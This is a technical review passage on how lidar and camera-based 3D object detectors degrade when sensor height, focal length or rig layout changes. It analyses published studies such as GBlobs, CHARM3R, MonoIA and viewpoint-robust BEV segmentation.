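Moving a detector from a car to a truck can raise its lidar by a metre. Every object then sits a metre lower in the sensor's coordinates, and the beams land in different places. Adding a constant to the height coordinate corrects the offset but cannot restore the original beam pattern.

### The vertical offset

A lidar measures positions from itself. If it sits 1.8 m above the road, the road lies at $z=-1.8$ m and the middle of a car 1.5 m tall at $-1.05$ m. From 2.8 m up, the same car's middle is at $-2.05$ m. A detector that keeps placing cars at the height it learned puts the box a metre too high. If the box is otherwise perfect, its overlap with the true box depends only on the car's height $H$ and the vertical error $\delta$:

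$$IoU_{3D}=\frac{H-\delta}{H+\delta}=\frac{1.5-1}{1.5+1}=0.2$$

A vertical error in a predicted box lowers its 3D intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, and any horizontal error lowers it further. If the error is only vertical, the two boxes still coincide when seen from above, so bird's-eye-view (BEV) AP can stay high while 3D AP falls almost to zero. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.7, a car's box can be at most 26 cm too high or too low. For a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, scored at a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 57 cm. The nuScenes rule matches boxes by distance on the ground, so it ignores vertical errors.

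Detectors differ in how far their predicted boxes follow the lowered points. SECOND and the standard PV-RCNN start from anchors, which are boxes with a preset size and a preset vertical position relative to the origin. On mostly flat roads that position is nearly right for every training car, so the network learns to make only small vertical corrections. These designs usually express the correction as a fraction of the anchor's height, so moving a box down by a metre requires a value of about −0.67, which the network has rarely if ever had to produce.

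Detectors also discard points outside a fixed volume. In most of its experiments, *GBlobs* keeps points between 2 m below the origin and 4 m above it. With raw sensor coordinates, that volume barely includes the road for a lidar mounted at 1.8 m. For a lidar at 2.8 m, it would exclude everything less than 80 cm above the road, including more than half the height of the example car. Extending the volume downward would keep those points, but their heights would still differ from those in the training data.

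### Where the beams land

A beam that points down at an angle $\alpha$ from height $h$ meets flat ground at distance $d=h/\tan\alpha$. As the lidar turns, the beam traces a ring of that radius on the road. Raising the lidar from 1.8 m to 2.8 m multiplies the radius of every ring by 1.56. The table shows some consequences for a lidar with KITTI's field of view and 64 evenly spaced beams.

| | Lidar at 1.8 m | Lidar at 2.8 m |
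|---|---|---|
| Where a beam 5° below horizontal meets the road | 21 m | 32 m |
| Nearest road that the lowest beam reaches | 4.1 m | 6.4 m |
| Gap between neighbouring rings 30 m away | 3.7 m | 2.4 m |
| Visible part of a car at 30 m, behind another at 20 m | top 15 cm | top 65 cm |

The higher lidar, at 2.8 m, covers distant road more densely and can see over traffic. It would place about three scan lines on the visible strip of the partly hidden car, compared with at most one for the lidar at 1.8 m. The higher lidar does worse close to the vehicle. Its lowest beam would pass half a metre above the head of a 1 m tall child standing 3 m away, while the lower lidar's lowest beam would hit the child.

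A detector trained with the lidar at 1.8 m has learned what the road looks like around a car, which surfaces return points and how much of a partly hidden car is usually visible. Raising the lidar to 2.8 m changes all three. More beams strike roofs and bonnets, for example. On a car 10 m away, about three scan lines would cross a 2 m long roof from 2.8 m, compared with at most one from 1.8 m.

### Moving the origin to the ground

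The usual correction adds the mounting height to every point's vertical coordinate:

$$z_{\text{ground}}=z_{\text{sensor}}+h$$

Shifting the points vertically by the lidar's mounting height puts the road at about zero on every vehicle, so the anchors and the input volume fit again. *GBlobs* describes this shift as common practice in research on transfer between datasets. It requires only the mounting height. Systems that merge several lidars have to convert all the points to one vehicle frame anyway, and if that frame has a fixed height above the road, the conversion removes the offset.

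The rings, the blind zone near the vehicle, the surfaces in view and the shadow of the vehicle's own body do not change. If a lidar sits 30 cm above the middle of a bus roof that is 3 m high and 2.5 m wide, the roof blocks every beam steeper than the line from the lidar to the roof's edge. To the side, the lidar cannot detect the road within about 14 m. The bus described earlier has no main roof lidar for this reason.

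Tilt needs a separate correction because a pitched lidar misplaces objects ahead and behind in opposite vertical directions, which no constant offset can correct. If the stored extrinsics include the tilt, software can rotate the points back to level, but the beams still reach farther in one direction than in the other.

A more drastic remedy is to withhold absolute coordinates from the network. *GBlobs* describes the points in each voxel by their spread around their own mean $\mu$:

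$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu)(p_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

Raising or lowering all the points together leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged. The argument for using $\Sigma$ is that detectors learn a "geometric shortcut", relying on an object's position instead of its shape. The network can still infer position from the voxel grid, so it can place its boxes.

A Voxel R-CNN detector trained on Waymo and run on KITTI had a car AP of 66.7 in bird's-eye view (BEV) but only 19.3 in 3D. With the new input, the scores rose to 87.3 and 78.8. Either vertical errors or incorrect box heights would produce the original 47-point gap between BEV and 3D AP. Pedestrians showed almost no gap (66.6 and 64.0). Because pedestrians are scored with a looser threshold, this is consistent with vertical errors of a few tens of centimetres but not of a metre.

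Most of the improvement seems to come from removing absolute position rather than from the particular description of shape. Simple distances relative to the voxel already gave a 3D AP of 74.6 for cars. In transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, adding $\Sigma$ to the coordinates raised 3D mAP only from 21.1 to 22.5, whereas using $\Sigma$ alone gave 37.6. These datasets differ in much more than lidar height, so the results show that absolute coordinates can make a detector less accurate, but they don't isolate the effect of a higher mounting.

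### How good a placement is

Experiments on lidar placement answer two different questions. The change in accuracy when a detector moves from placement $p$ to placement $q$ splits in the same way as the loss from removing beams:

$$A_{p\to p}-A_{p\to q}=\underbrace{(A_{p\to p}-A_{q\to q})}_{\text{placement quality}}+\underbrace{(A_{q\to q}-A_{p\to q})}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

Studies that train a new detector for every placement measure only the quality term. They help an engineer decide where to mount the lidars, but they do not predict how an existing detector will perform when the placement changes. The quality term can also be negative, because the new placement may be better.

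Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used CARLA, a driving simulator, for an early study of lidar placement, *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They replayed the same traffic past vehicles with four 16-beam lidars in different arrangements and collected about 45,000 frames for each arrangement. They then fine-tuned KITTI-trained detectors separately on each arrangement's data. They merged the lidar points in the vehicle's coordinate frame, so the results reflect differences in coverage rather than a vertical offset in the points.

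Li, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?*, repeated the comparison with much sparser lidars and 11,200 training frames per placement. The table gives car detection accuracy for four arrangements that both groups tested. The PV-RCNN and PointRCNN columns are 3D AP from Hu and colleagues, and the others are mAP from Li and colleagues, so the values are comparable only within a column.

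| Arrangement on the roof | PV-RCNN | PointRCNN | PointPillars | BEVFusion-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (stacked vertically) | 52.2 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 52.5 |
| Line (in a row across the roof) | 55.5 | 48.3 | 43.4 | 49.3 |
| Pyramid (one in front, three behind, the middle one raised) | 57.4 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 51.0 |
| Trapezoid (two in front, two behind) | 57.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 50.2 |

Placement changed scores by up to 10 points in the earlier study and 3 in the later one. The central stack was the worst placement in one study but the best of these four in the other. Tilting the side lidars of the pyramid lowered PointRCNN's score from 44.3 to 36.9, but tilting those of the line raised the scores of all three detectors that Li and colleagues list. The best placement also depended on the object, and PointRCNN detected vans and cyclists best with the central stack. An engineer would need to repeat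 the test with their own lidars and traffic before relying on either paper's ranking.

Both groups proposed a quicker substitute for retraining. They divide the space around the vehicle into voxels, estimate from recorded scenes how often each voxel contains an object, and trace the lidar beams to see which voxels they cross. From this they compute a score that estimates how much uncertainty about the scene a placement leaves. Li and colleagues extended the score from object boxes to all kinds of surface, which accounts better for occlusion, and used it to search for placements. Their optimised layout gave the best detection results with all three detectors, but beat the best conventional layout by less than a point. They also found that results improved when the lidars had a greater average height and more varied heights, and suggest that the greater average height helps by widening the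 field of view. Neither group's score accounts for the detector's training data, so two placements could score equally well even if a detector trained on one performs poorly on the other.

### Moving a detector to an unseen placement

*The RoboSense Challenge* directly tested how well detectors transfer to new lidar placements, using data from the same simulator. According to the winning team's report, *GBlobs*, the organisers supplied 8,000 labelled frames from four placements for training and validation, then tested on 10,000 frames from six undisclosed ones. The baseline, a lidar-only version of the detector BEVFusion, reached 87.9 mAP on the original four placements. On the new ones it scored 60.5 in the official results and 63.0 in one team's comparison, a loss of 25 to 27 points.

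That loss is far larger than the differences between placements after retraining, which suggests that mismatch caused most of it. The comparison is loose, because the challenge used different scenes and six object classes, and nobody published a detector trained on the secret placements. For the objects the baseline did find, the average position error on the ground plane was only 12 cm, so the loss came mainly from missed objects and false or badly ranked detections. Vertical errors would not have affected the score.

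The winning entry reached 78.4 mAP. It used the local shape features within 30 m and an ordinary coordinate-based detector at longer range, where voxels often hold too few points to have a measurable shape. On the known placements, the new features added 1.7 points and averaging over ten rotated, flipped and rescaled copies of each scan added another 1.1. The team published no breakdown for the unseen placements, so how much each contributed there is unknown. The team had also reduced the weight of size and heading errors in training to raise mAP. Its headings were wrong by 76 degrees on average, compared with 90 for random headings, so a planner could hardly use the boxes. The baseline's heading error was 67 degrees, so changed placement was not the only cause.

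The source of the improvement is clearer in another entry, where merging several consecutive scans raised the baseline from 60.5 to 72.9 and adding training data from mixed placements raised it only to 74.3. All three top entries merged scans. Much of the recoverable loss may therefore have come from having too few points in the areas the new layouts covered least, although extra scans would probably help a detector on its original placement too. The runner-up's detector, which combined scan merging, mixed placements and averaging over altered copies, still dropped from 90.4 on known placements to 74.6 on new ones.

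Taxi and bus data from Tanaka and colleagues provide all three terms of the equation on real roads. The taxi detector scored 5.5 points lower on the bus than on the taxi, and 8.9 points lower on the bus than a detector trained for it. The 5.5-point drop understates the mismatch because the attainable score is higher on the bus. That higher score may come from the different test scenes. Mounting height explains only an unknown part of the mismatch, since the lidars also differ in number and type.

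Buses account for nearly nine tenths of the difference in mAP between the taxi detector and a detector trained on both vehicles' data. The taxi detector scored 36.4 on buses, against 86.6 for the joint detector. It scored 72.0 against 75.0 on cars and slightly higher than the joint detector on pedestrians. Large vehicles close to low corner lidars may look unlike anything a roof lidar records. But the taxi detector scored only 49.7 on buses even in its own data, and training on both vehicles' data raised that score to 66.4, so a shortage of good examples is at least part of the explanation.

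Further training on a tenth of the labelled bus data brought the taxi detector to 61.8 mAP, almost matching a detector trained from scratch on all of it. Labels generated by a larger detector lowered mAP to 52.0 and the pedestrian score from 65.0 to 58.6. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the drop to poor automatic labels for small objects.

Moving a detector from a car to a robot changes several things at once. The robot in *UADA3D* (2024) travels on pavements with a 16-beam lidar, so the sensor's position, the point density and the surroundings all differ from those in the car training data. In another track of *The RoboSense Challenge*, teams adapted car-trained detectors to a four-legged robot. The winning detector's car AP was 64.2 at an IoU of 0.5 but 25.4 at 0.7, so it found many cars without placing their boxes precisely. Vertical errors and the swaying of the robot's body could both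 contribute to this imprecision.

The cleanest test of sensor height for trucks uses cameras. *CHARM3R* (2025) trains detectors at car height and tests them 0.76 m higher in simulation. The same design would work for lidar. Researchers could replay identical traffic past lidars at 1.8 m and 2.8 m, train a detector at each height and test each detector at both heights, with and without moving the coordinate origin to the ground. The results would separate the effects of the vertical coordinate offset and the mismatch in scan pattern from the benefit of the higher view. *TruckDrive* (2026), a highway driving dataset with lidar and camera benchmarks, could then supply real scans for checking whether the simulated losses hold at motorway distances.

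## Focal length and camera height in single-camera 3D detection

A monocular detector infers depth from patterns in its training images, such as an object's apparent size and the pixel row where it meets the road. A new lens changes both, while a new mounting height mainly changes the pixel row. The studies below measured the resulting loss of accuracy, but not whether confidence scores also fell.

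### Depth from apparent size

Rearranging the pinhole relation $h=fH/Z$ between an object's real height $H$ and its height $h$ in pixels gives its depth:

$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}$$

A detector can measure a car's height in the image, $h$, and can estimate its real height, $H$, because most cars are about equally tall. But the relation it has learned between $h$ and the car's depth, $Z$, may hold only for the training camera's focal length, $f$.

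A car 1.5 m tall and 40 m away is 56 pixels tall at a focal length of 1,500 pixels. A detector that learned the relation at 1,000 pixels places it at 1,000 × 1.5 / 56, or about 27 m. In general, such a detector outputs

$$\hat Z = Z\,\frac{f_{\text{train}}}{f_{\text{new}}}$$

The error is a fixed share of the distance, so it's 13 m for a car at 40 m and about 3 m for a car at 10 m. Moving to a shorter focal length is more dangerous. If the detector had been trained at a focal length of 1,500 pixels and the new camera had 1,000, the car at 40 m would seem to be at 60 m, and the vehicle might brake too late.

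Like the focal length, the object's true height is unknown. An object 1 m tall at 27 m fills about as many pixels as a car 1.5 m tall at 40 m. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Kumar, 2025) calls this problem scale-depth ambiguity. Overestimating an object's height by 10 per cent therefore puts it 10 per cent too far away, even if the focal length is correct.

Small depth errors matter a great deal under strict scoring. By the same overlap calculation as for vertical errors, if a 4 m long car is seen from directly behind, an otherwise perfect box falls below an IoU of 0.7 once its depth is wrong by more than 71 cm. For a car 40 m away, that is 1.8 per cent of the distance.

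### How resizing changes the focal length

Ulurak and Kıraç (2026), in *MonoMIP*, give the new focal length and principal point of an image that software scales by a factor $s$ and then crops by $o$ pixels at the left or top edge:

$$f'=s f,\qquad c'=s c-o$$

Resizing an image to half its width and height halves its focal length in pixels, while cropping it only moves the principal point $c$. The relevant focal length is therefore that of the image the network receives. Waymo's front camera has a focal length of 2,050 pixels in images 1,920 pixels wide. Shrinking them to nuScenes' width of 1,600 pixels reduces the focal length to 1,708. A detector that kept nuScenes' relation between apparent size and depth would then place a car that is 30 m away at 22 m, compared with the 18 m calculated earlier for full-size images.

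Resizing the image can also correct a mismatch in focal length. Shrinking the Waymo image to 61 per cent of its size gives it nuScenes' focal length of 1,250 pixels, and the car at 30 m is then 63 pixels tall in both. The detector doesn't need retraining, but the smaller image shows less detail of distant objects. If the new camera has a shorter focal length than the training camera, its image has to be enlarged, which adds no detail and may push its edges outside the network's input area.

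### Rescaling depth with a virtual focal length

A developer can leave the images alone and rescale the depths. The idea is to train the network to predict the depth at which an object would look the same through one fixed, imaginary camera. *MoCA3D* (2026), following an earlier detector called Cube R-CNN, defines this virtual depth as

$$d_v=d\cdot\frac{f_v}{f}\cdot\frac{I}{I_v}$$

where $d$ is the real depth, $f$ the camera's focal length and $I$ the image height in pixels. The reference values $f_v$ and $I_v$ are the same for every camera, and *MoCA3D* sets both to 512. The second fraction accounts for resizing all images to a common height.

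Before training, the developer converts every depth label to virtual depth, and the network learns to predict these values. On a new vehicle, software multiplies the prediction by $f/f_v$ and $I_v/I$ to recover metres. If the virtual focal length is 1,000 pixels and we ignore image height for simplicity, the car 40 m away, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, has a virtual depth of about 27 m. This was the wrong answer in the earlier example, but here it is a correct intermediate value, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives 40 m.

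The method depends on knowing the new focal length. If it is unknown, *MoCA3D* uses the reference value of 512. For Waymo's front camera, this would place a car that is 30 m away at 7.5 m.

Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*, tested virtual depth while training a detector called MonoCoP on KITTI and nuScenes together. On KITTI, the detector scored about 24 in 3D AP when trained on KITTI alone. Adding nuScenes images lowered this to 17.3, and virtual depth raised it to 23.2. On nuScenes, the score fell from 7.4 to 6.2 with joint training and returned to 7.4 with virtual depth. This simple rescaling thus removed most of the conflict between the two cameras, but both were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would do with a third camera.

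### Giving the focal length to the network

A network can also take the focal length as an input. MonoDGP, a recent monocular detector, predicts an object's real height $H$ and its height in pixels $h$, then estimates depth as $fH/h$ plus a learned correction, where $f$ is the focal length. MonoCoP builds on the same design. These detectors partly adjust to a new lens because the formula uses the new camera's focal length, but their image features and corrections are still learned from the training camera.

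MonoIA, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes the features depend on the focal length too. It has four steps:

1. Software resizes KITTI images to imitate focal lengths of 700, 900, 1,100 and 1,300 pixels.
2. For each focal length, the language model GPT-4o writes 24 short descriptions of how the view looks, for example how wide it is and how large distant objects appear. A text encoder, CLIP, turns them into lists of numbers, and their average becomes the code for that focal length.
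3. A small network converts the code, which stays fixed during training, and adds the result to the image features and to the candidate objects.
4. On a new camera, the detector uses the code of the nearest training focal length if it lies within 32 pixels. Otherwise it interpolates between the two nearest.

The use of language is surprising because the descriptions contain no geometry beyond the focal length itself. For a pinhole camera in a fixed position, a longer focal length only enlarges the image around the principal point. The descriptions may supply a well-spaced code for the focal length. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP gives almost the same code to different bare numbers, but its codes for the descriptions change smoothly with focal length. When they replaced the codes with a linear layer that takes the raw intrinsics, 3D AP on ordinary KITTI images fell from 24.4 to 22.2.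 They did not try a smooth mathematical encoding of the number, so the result doesn't show that a language model is necessary.

### How well MonoIA handles other focal lengths

Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on KITTI images resized to 17 focal lengths, and the table shows 3D AP at some of them. MonoIA was trained on four focal lengths at once, including 700 and 1,300. Each of the other detectors had four separate copies, each trained on one of those focal lengths.

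| Focal length (pixels) | 600 | 700 (trained) | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,300 (trained) | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDETR | 14.1 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| MonoCoP | 18.2 | 23.9 | 22.5 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| MonoIA | 22.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 17.0 |

MonoCoP's score falls by about 11 points as focal length increases from 700 to 1,250 pixels. Mismatch explains only about half of this fall, because even the copy trained at 1,300 pixels scored only 18.5 there. Enlarging an image pushes objects past its edges and adds no detail, which probably makes the test harder for any detector. MonoIA avoids most of the loss from mismatch, scoring almost as well at 1,250 pixels as at 1,300. It does less well outside its training range, dropping to 17.0 at 1,400 pixels.

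None of the older detectors fails as completely as the hypothetical detector in the worked example. A detector that ignored a change in focal length from 700 to 1,000 pixels would place a car 30 m away at 21 m, and its AP would be close to zero. MonoCoP still scores 17.7, presumably because it uses the correct focal length to compute part of the depth.

The comparison favours MonoIA, which was trained on four focal lengths, while each copy of the other detectors was trained on one. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which copy they tested on focal lengths left out of training. The scores decline almost steadily from 750 pixels upwards, which suggests they used a copy trained near 700 pixels. A comparison with MonoCoP trained on all four focal lengths would be fairer. Zhang and colleagues did train MonoCoP on the resized images, which lowered its score on ordinary KITTI images from 23.6 to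 21.7, but they give no results for that version at focal lengths left out of training.

MonoIA also benefited from training on several datasets. Adding nuScenes to the training data raised its KITTI score from 24.4 to 26.5, and adding Waymo as well raised it to 28.9. Part of this gain came from taller input images. At the original image size, the two scores with added data were 25.1 and 26.3.

Most of these tests vary only the focal length, although the intrinsics also include the principal point. Zhang and colleagues justified this choice by changing each parameter by 200 pixels on KITTI. The principal-point change reduced accuracy only marginally, and the focal-length change reduced it far more. They explain that the focal length sets the relation between size and depth, whereas a principal-point shift mainly slides the image, which modern networks tolerate well. They also note that the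 principal point lies near the image centre in all the common datasets.

The finding is plausible, but it is published without figures, and the direction of the shift isn't specified. A sideways shift leaves both depth cues intact, while a vertical shift changes the image row where each object meets the road, which should affect any detector that relies on that row.

### Depth from the point of contact with the road

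For a level camera at height $H_c$ above flat ground, the row $v_b$ where an object touches the road gives its depth, as described earlier:

$$Z=\frac{fH_c}{v_b-c_v}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the camera at 1.5 m, an object 30 m away meets the road 50 pixels below the principal point. Raising the camera to 2.0 m moves the contact point to about 67 pixels below. A detector that still uses a height of 1.5 m computes 1,000 × 1.5 / 67 and places the object at about 22.5 m. If the camera were lowered to 1.0 m, the detector would place the object at 45 m.

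The object's apparent size hardly changes when the camera rises, so the size cue still gives about 30 m. The two cues now disagree, and the detector's error depends on how much weight it learned to give each. By contrast, a change in focal length scales the object's size in the image and its distance below the principal point by the same factor, so both cues give the same wrong depth. This change is easier to correct because a single multiplication corrects both estimates.

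Depth estimated from the contact point is sensitive to errors in that point's position and in the camera's tilt, even when the camera height is right. Ulurak and Kıraç calculate that a detector using KITTI's camera, mounted at 1.65 m, will place an object at 30 m about 13 m too far away if it treats a point 0.5 m above the road as lying on it. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels tilts upwards by one degree, everything in the image moves down by about 17 pixels. For the object at 30 m, that has almost the same effect as raising the camera by half a metre.

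### Testing detectors at other camera heights

*CHARM3R* measures this effect in images from the CARLA simulator, with cameras that imitate those of nuScenes. The detectors trained on 25,000 images from one simulated town, all taken at car height. The tests used 5,000 images from another town, with the camera between 0.70 m lower and 0.76 m higher, to cover camera heights from small robots to trucks. At 0.76 m below car height, the vehicle's own bonnet blocked the view.

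The detector GUP Net scored 53.8 in 3D AP (at an IoU of 0.7) with the camera at car height, 9.5 at the lowest camera height and 7.2 at the highest. DEVIANT, a detector designed to respond predictably when objects move nearer or farther, did no better, falling from 50.2 to 8.6 and 6.3. At a looser IoU threshold of 0.5, GUP Net's score fell from 76.5 to about 41 at both extremes, so it still found many of the cars but misplaced them.

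Depth was the largest source of error. With the highest camera, replacing each box's predicted depth with the true depth raised GUP Net's score from 7.2 to 39.0, while replacing the predicted size with the true size left the score unchanged. On average, the detector placed objects 0.63 m too near when the camera was high and 0.53 m too far away when it was low. The contact-point rule predicts errors in the same directions, but much larger ones. Under that rule, raising a camera from 1.5 m to 2.26 m would make an object 30 m away appear 10 m too near. Signed errors can partly cancel in an average, but the gap suggests that GUP Net relies mostly on other cues, such as size. Even so, an error of 0.63 m is close to the 0.71 m limit that an IoU threshold of 0.7 sets for a 4 m car.

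### Why two depth estimates err in opposite directions

*CHARM3R* combines the usual learned depth, which it calls regressed depth, with a depth computed from the contact point and the new camera height. The stated reason is that the two depths have errors of opposite sign.

For regressed depth, the proof assumes that the network lowers its estimate by a fixed amount $\beta$ for each pixel that an object moves down the image. Raising the camera by $\Delta H$ moves an object at depth $z$ down by $f\Delta H/z$ pixels, so the average error is

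$$-\beta\,\frac{f\,\Delta H}{z}$$

A higher camera therefore makes objects seem nearer than they are, and a lower one farther away. Real networks aren't linear, but the measured errors are in these directions.

The proof for ground-based depth is weaker. If $v_b$ is the contact row before the camera rises, the depth computed after the change is

$$\hat z=\frac{H_c+\Delta H}{\dfrac{v_b-c_v}{f}+\dfrac{\Delta H}{z}}$$

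On flat ground, $(v_b-c_v)/f$ equals $H_c/z$, so the whole expression equals $z$ and there is no error. *CHARM3R* obtains a positive error by dropping $\Delta H/z$ from the denominator, treating it as small, but the remaining term, $H_c/z$, is of similar size. For a camera raised from 1.5 m to 2.0 m and an object at 30 m, the full formula gives 30 m and the shortened one gives 40 m.

The shortened formula in effect describes a detector that uses the new camera height but finds the contact point in the old image row. Something like this could happen in practice, because the network has to estimate the contact point's position. It starts from the projected centre of the 3D box, moves down by half the height of the 2D box, and applies a correction learned with the camera at car height. When GUP Net used only ground-based depth, it placed objects an average of 0.55 m too far away with the highest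 camera and 0.80 m too near with the lowest. The opposite trends did occur in this simulation, but the theorem doesn't establish that they will occur elsewhere.

### What averaging recovers

The complete method takes the unweighted average of the two depths and trains the network with this average built in. With GUP Net, the average depth error fell to 7 cm or less at both extremes. The table shows 3D AP at an IoU of 0.7.

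| GUP Net version | Camera 0.70 m lower | Car height | Camera 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressed depth only | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| Ground-based depth only | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 |
| Average of the two (CHARM3R) | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| Trained at the tested height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

Letting the network learn how to weight the two depths removed most of the benefit, with scores of 8.3 for the lowest camera and 9.5 for the highest. Regressed depth is more accurate at car height, so a network trained only at that height would tend to favour it. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained detectors gave 12.9 and 18.4, better than regressed depth alone but worse than training with the averaged depth.

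Other remedies helped less. UniDrive warps the new image to look as if it came from the old height, assuming that everything is 50 m away. With nuScenes' focal length of about 1,250 pixels, raising the camera by 0.76 m moves an object at 50 m by 19 pixels but one at 15 m by 63, so no single distance suits the whole image. With the best distance for the dataset, the warp scored 12.3 with the highest camera. Supplying the camera geometry to the network as an extra input gave 10.1, which is unsurprising because the camera height never varied in training. Adding training images from the lowest camera helped at that height, but not with the highest camera.

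The abstract of *CHARM3R* claims an improvement of more than 45 per cent at unseen heights but doesn't specify the comparison. At the two extreme heights, scores at an IoU of 0.7 rose to between two and four times their original values, depending on the detector and the height. At an IoU of 0.5, they rose by 22 to 52 per cent.

With the highest camera, CHARM3R closed only 37 per cent of the gap between the original GUP Net and one trained at the test height, and with the lowest camera it closed 16 per cent. Averaging removes the systematic error across all objects, but individual depths can still be wrong in either direction. The opposite errors cancel less for distant objects, and beyond 30 m both versions detected almost nothing at this threshold.

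In the only test on real images, GUP Net was trained on nuScenes, with its camera at 1.51 m, and run on CODa, a campus robot dataset with a camera at 0.75 m. Its AP for cars at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.02. CHARM3R raised this to 0.30, compared with 28.6 for a detector trained on CODa, and lowered AP on nuScenes from 18.4 to 14.8. In the simulator, averaging also lowered GUP Net's AP at car height. At the same IoU, it fell from 76.5 to 74.5, and with a different backbone from 73.5 to 67.8. The campus and the robot's camera differ from nuScenes in much more than height, so the failure can't be attributed to height alone. Still, correcting for height did not come close to making the detector usable on the robot.

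### Wrong camera parameters without a changed camera

In the *CHARM3R* tests, the camera moves and the detector can have the correct new height. Ulurak and Kıraç tested the opposite case with their detector MonoMIP: the camera stays in place and the stored height is wrong. MonoMIP projects image features onto four horizontal planes at fixed heights, from the road to about the level of a car's roof, and uses the resulting maps to refine each object's position. The researchers moved all four planes together without retraining the detector or altering the images.

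| Shift of the assumed planes | 3D AP on KITTI |
|---|---|
| −0.20 m | 22.0 |
| −0.10 m | 23.5 |
| None | 25.8 |
| +0.10 m | 22.7 |
| +0.20 m | 19.2 |

A 10 cm error in the measured camera height lowers AP by roughly 2 to 3 points. Measuring the height again would recover all the lost AP, because the images still match the model's weights. If the camera's height has actually changed, correct measurements fix the projection but not the relation the model has learned between image rows and depth. The losses in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the height changes in *CHARM3R* are several times larger and MonoMIP makes its first depth estimate without using the camera height.

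The exact heights of the planes matter less than keeping them the same in training and in use, because the network can evidently adapt to different sets of planes during training but not to a shift afterwards. Ulurak and Kıraç trained versions with planes in different positions, none at road level. One scored 25.3, equal to the average of ten training runs of the standard design, and another scored 24.3.

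MonoMIP is much more sensitive to an error in the focal length. Changing the value supplied to the network by 2.5 per cent, again with the images unchanged, lowered AP from 25.8 to about 15. Most of the loss came from the formula $fH/h$. Changing $f$ only there lowered AP to about 17, while changing it only in the projection onto the planes lowered it to about 24. The size of the loss makes sense because a 2.5 per cent depth error at 30 m is 75 cm, just over the limit for a 4 m car. Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss when they ran detectors on images with a focal length of 750 pixels but supplied a value that was off by 15 pixels, or 2 per cent. MonoCoP fell from 22.5 to 15.4 and MonoIA from 24.1 to 19.0.

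The explicit formula that lets a detector adjust to a new lens also makes it depend on an accurate focal length. An engineer who fits a new camera has to measure its focal length to well within 2 per cent, and update the stored value whenever software resizes the images, before attributing any remaining loss of performance to the network's training.

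## Camera rig changes in multi-camera bird's-eye-view detection

A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector can fail on a new rig, meaning the set of cameras fixed to a vehicle, even though its projection adjusts exactly to the new camera parameters. In direct transfer between datasets, BEVDepth, a successor of BEVDet, reached an mAP of only 0.040 on Waymo after training on nuScenes, compared with 0.552 after training on Waymo itself. The studies below measured only accuracy, not confidence scores.

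### What the projection leaves uncorrected

Like BEVDet, BEVDepth scores candidate depths for each pixel. It uses lidar measurements to supervise these scores during training. The camera parameters determine the line along which a feature can lie, but its position on that line depends on the learned depth.

Kuang and colleagues shrink all images to a width of 704 pixels for this detector, which gives the front cameras focal lengths of about 550 pixels in nuScenes and 752 in Waymo. As calculated earlier, a network that relied on apparent size would then place a car 30 m away at 22 m. It would misplace every car beyond about 15 m by more than 4 m, the loosest nuScenes matching threshold. The measured position error is consistent with this. nuScenes averages the error over boxes within 2 m of a real object, and BEVDepth's average was 1.30 m, close to the 1.33 m expected from boxes scattered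 at random within that radius.

BEVFormer starts from the map and looks up each cell in the images, so it has no depth scores. But the line of sight to a car 30 m away also passes over the cells at 20 and 25 m, so all three cells are matched to the same pixel. The network has to learn which cell holds the car, and it can again use the car's apparent size to do this. BEVFormer also samples at learned offsets around each projected point, and those offsets suit the size of objects in the training images.

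PETR uses a small network to compute position codes from the 3D coordinates of points along each pixel's line of sight. The coordinates are correct on any rig, but the network was trained only on those from the training cameras, so its codes for other coordinates may be unreliable.

After training on nuScenes, BEVFormer scored 0.054 on Waymo and PETR scored 0.048. Their average heading errors were 92 and 88 degrees, about what random headings would give, while BEVDepth's was 45 degrees. On Lyft, whose rig is closer to that of nuScenes, BEVFormer scored 0.149, BEVDepth 0.112 and PETR only 0.013. The three detectors had different image encoders and input sizes, so these scores can't be used to rank the designs.

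### When correct parameters make accuracy worse

In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) studied the related task of marking the map cells that vehicles occupy, scored by the IoU between the marked and true cells. One of their networks, Cross View Transformers (CVT), feeds the camera parameters into learned layers, much as PETR does. They trained it on 30,000 real images from one front camera and tested it in a photorealistic simulator with the camera tilted or moved. It scored 17.0 per cent on the original viewpoint.

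The table compares three ways of handling a new viewpoint. The first two columns use the same trained network and test images, and differ only in the extrinsics the network receives.

| Change to the camera | New, correct extrinsics | Old extrinsics | Retrained on synthesised views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch −10° | 1.4 | 7.8 | 16.5 |
| Pitch −5° | 3.7 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Pitch +5° | 1.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
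| Moved 1.5 m in depth | 1.7 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| Raised 0.2 m | 9.4 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| Raised 0.8 m | 0.3 | 17.0 | 21.4 |

CVT did better with the wrong extrinsics than with the correct ones in every case. Measured extrinsics on real vehicles vary slightly, so CVT had learned to use them, but the correct values for the new viewpoint lay far outside the small range it had trained on. In a separate experiment in the CARLA simulator, the training extrinsics never varied, and CVT learned to ignore them. It still lost accuracy at new viewpoints, solely because the images had changed.

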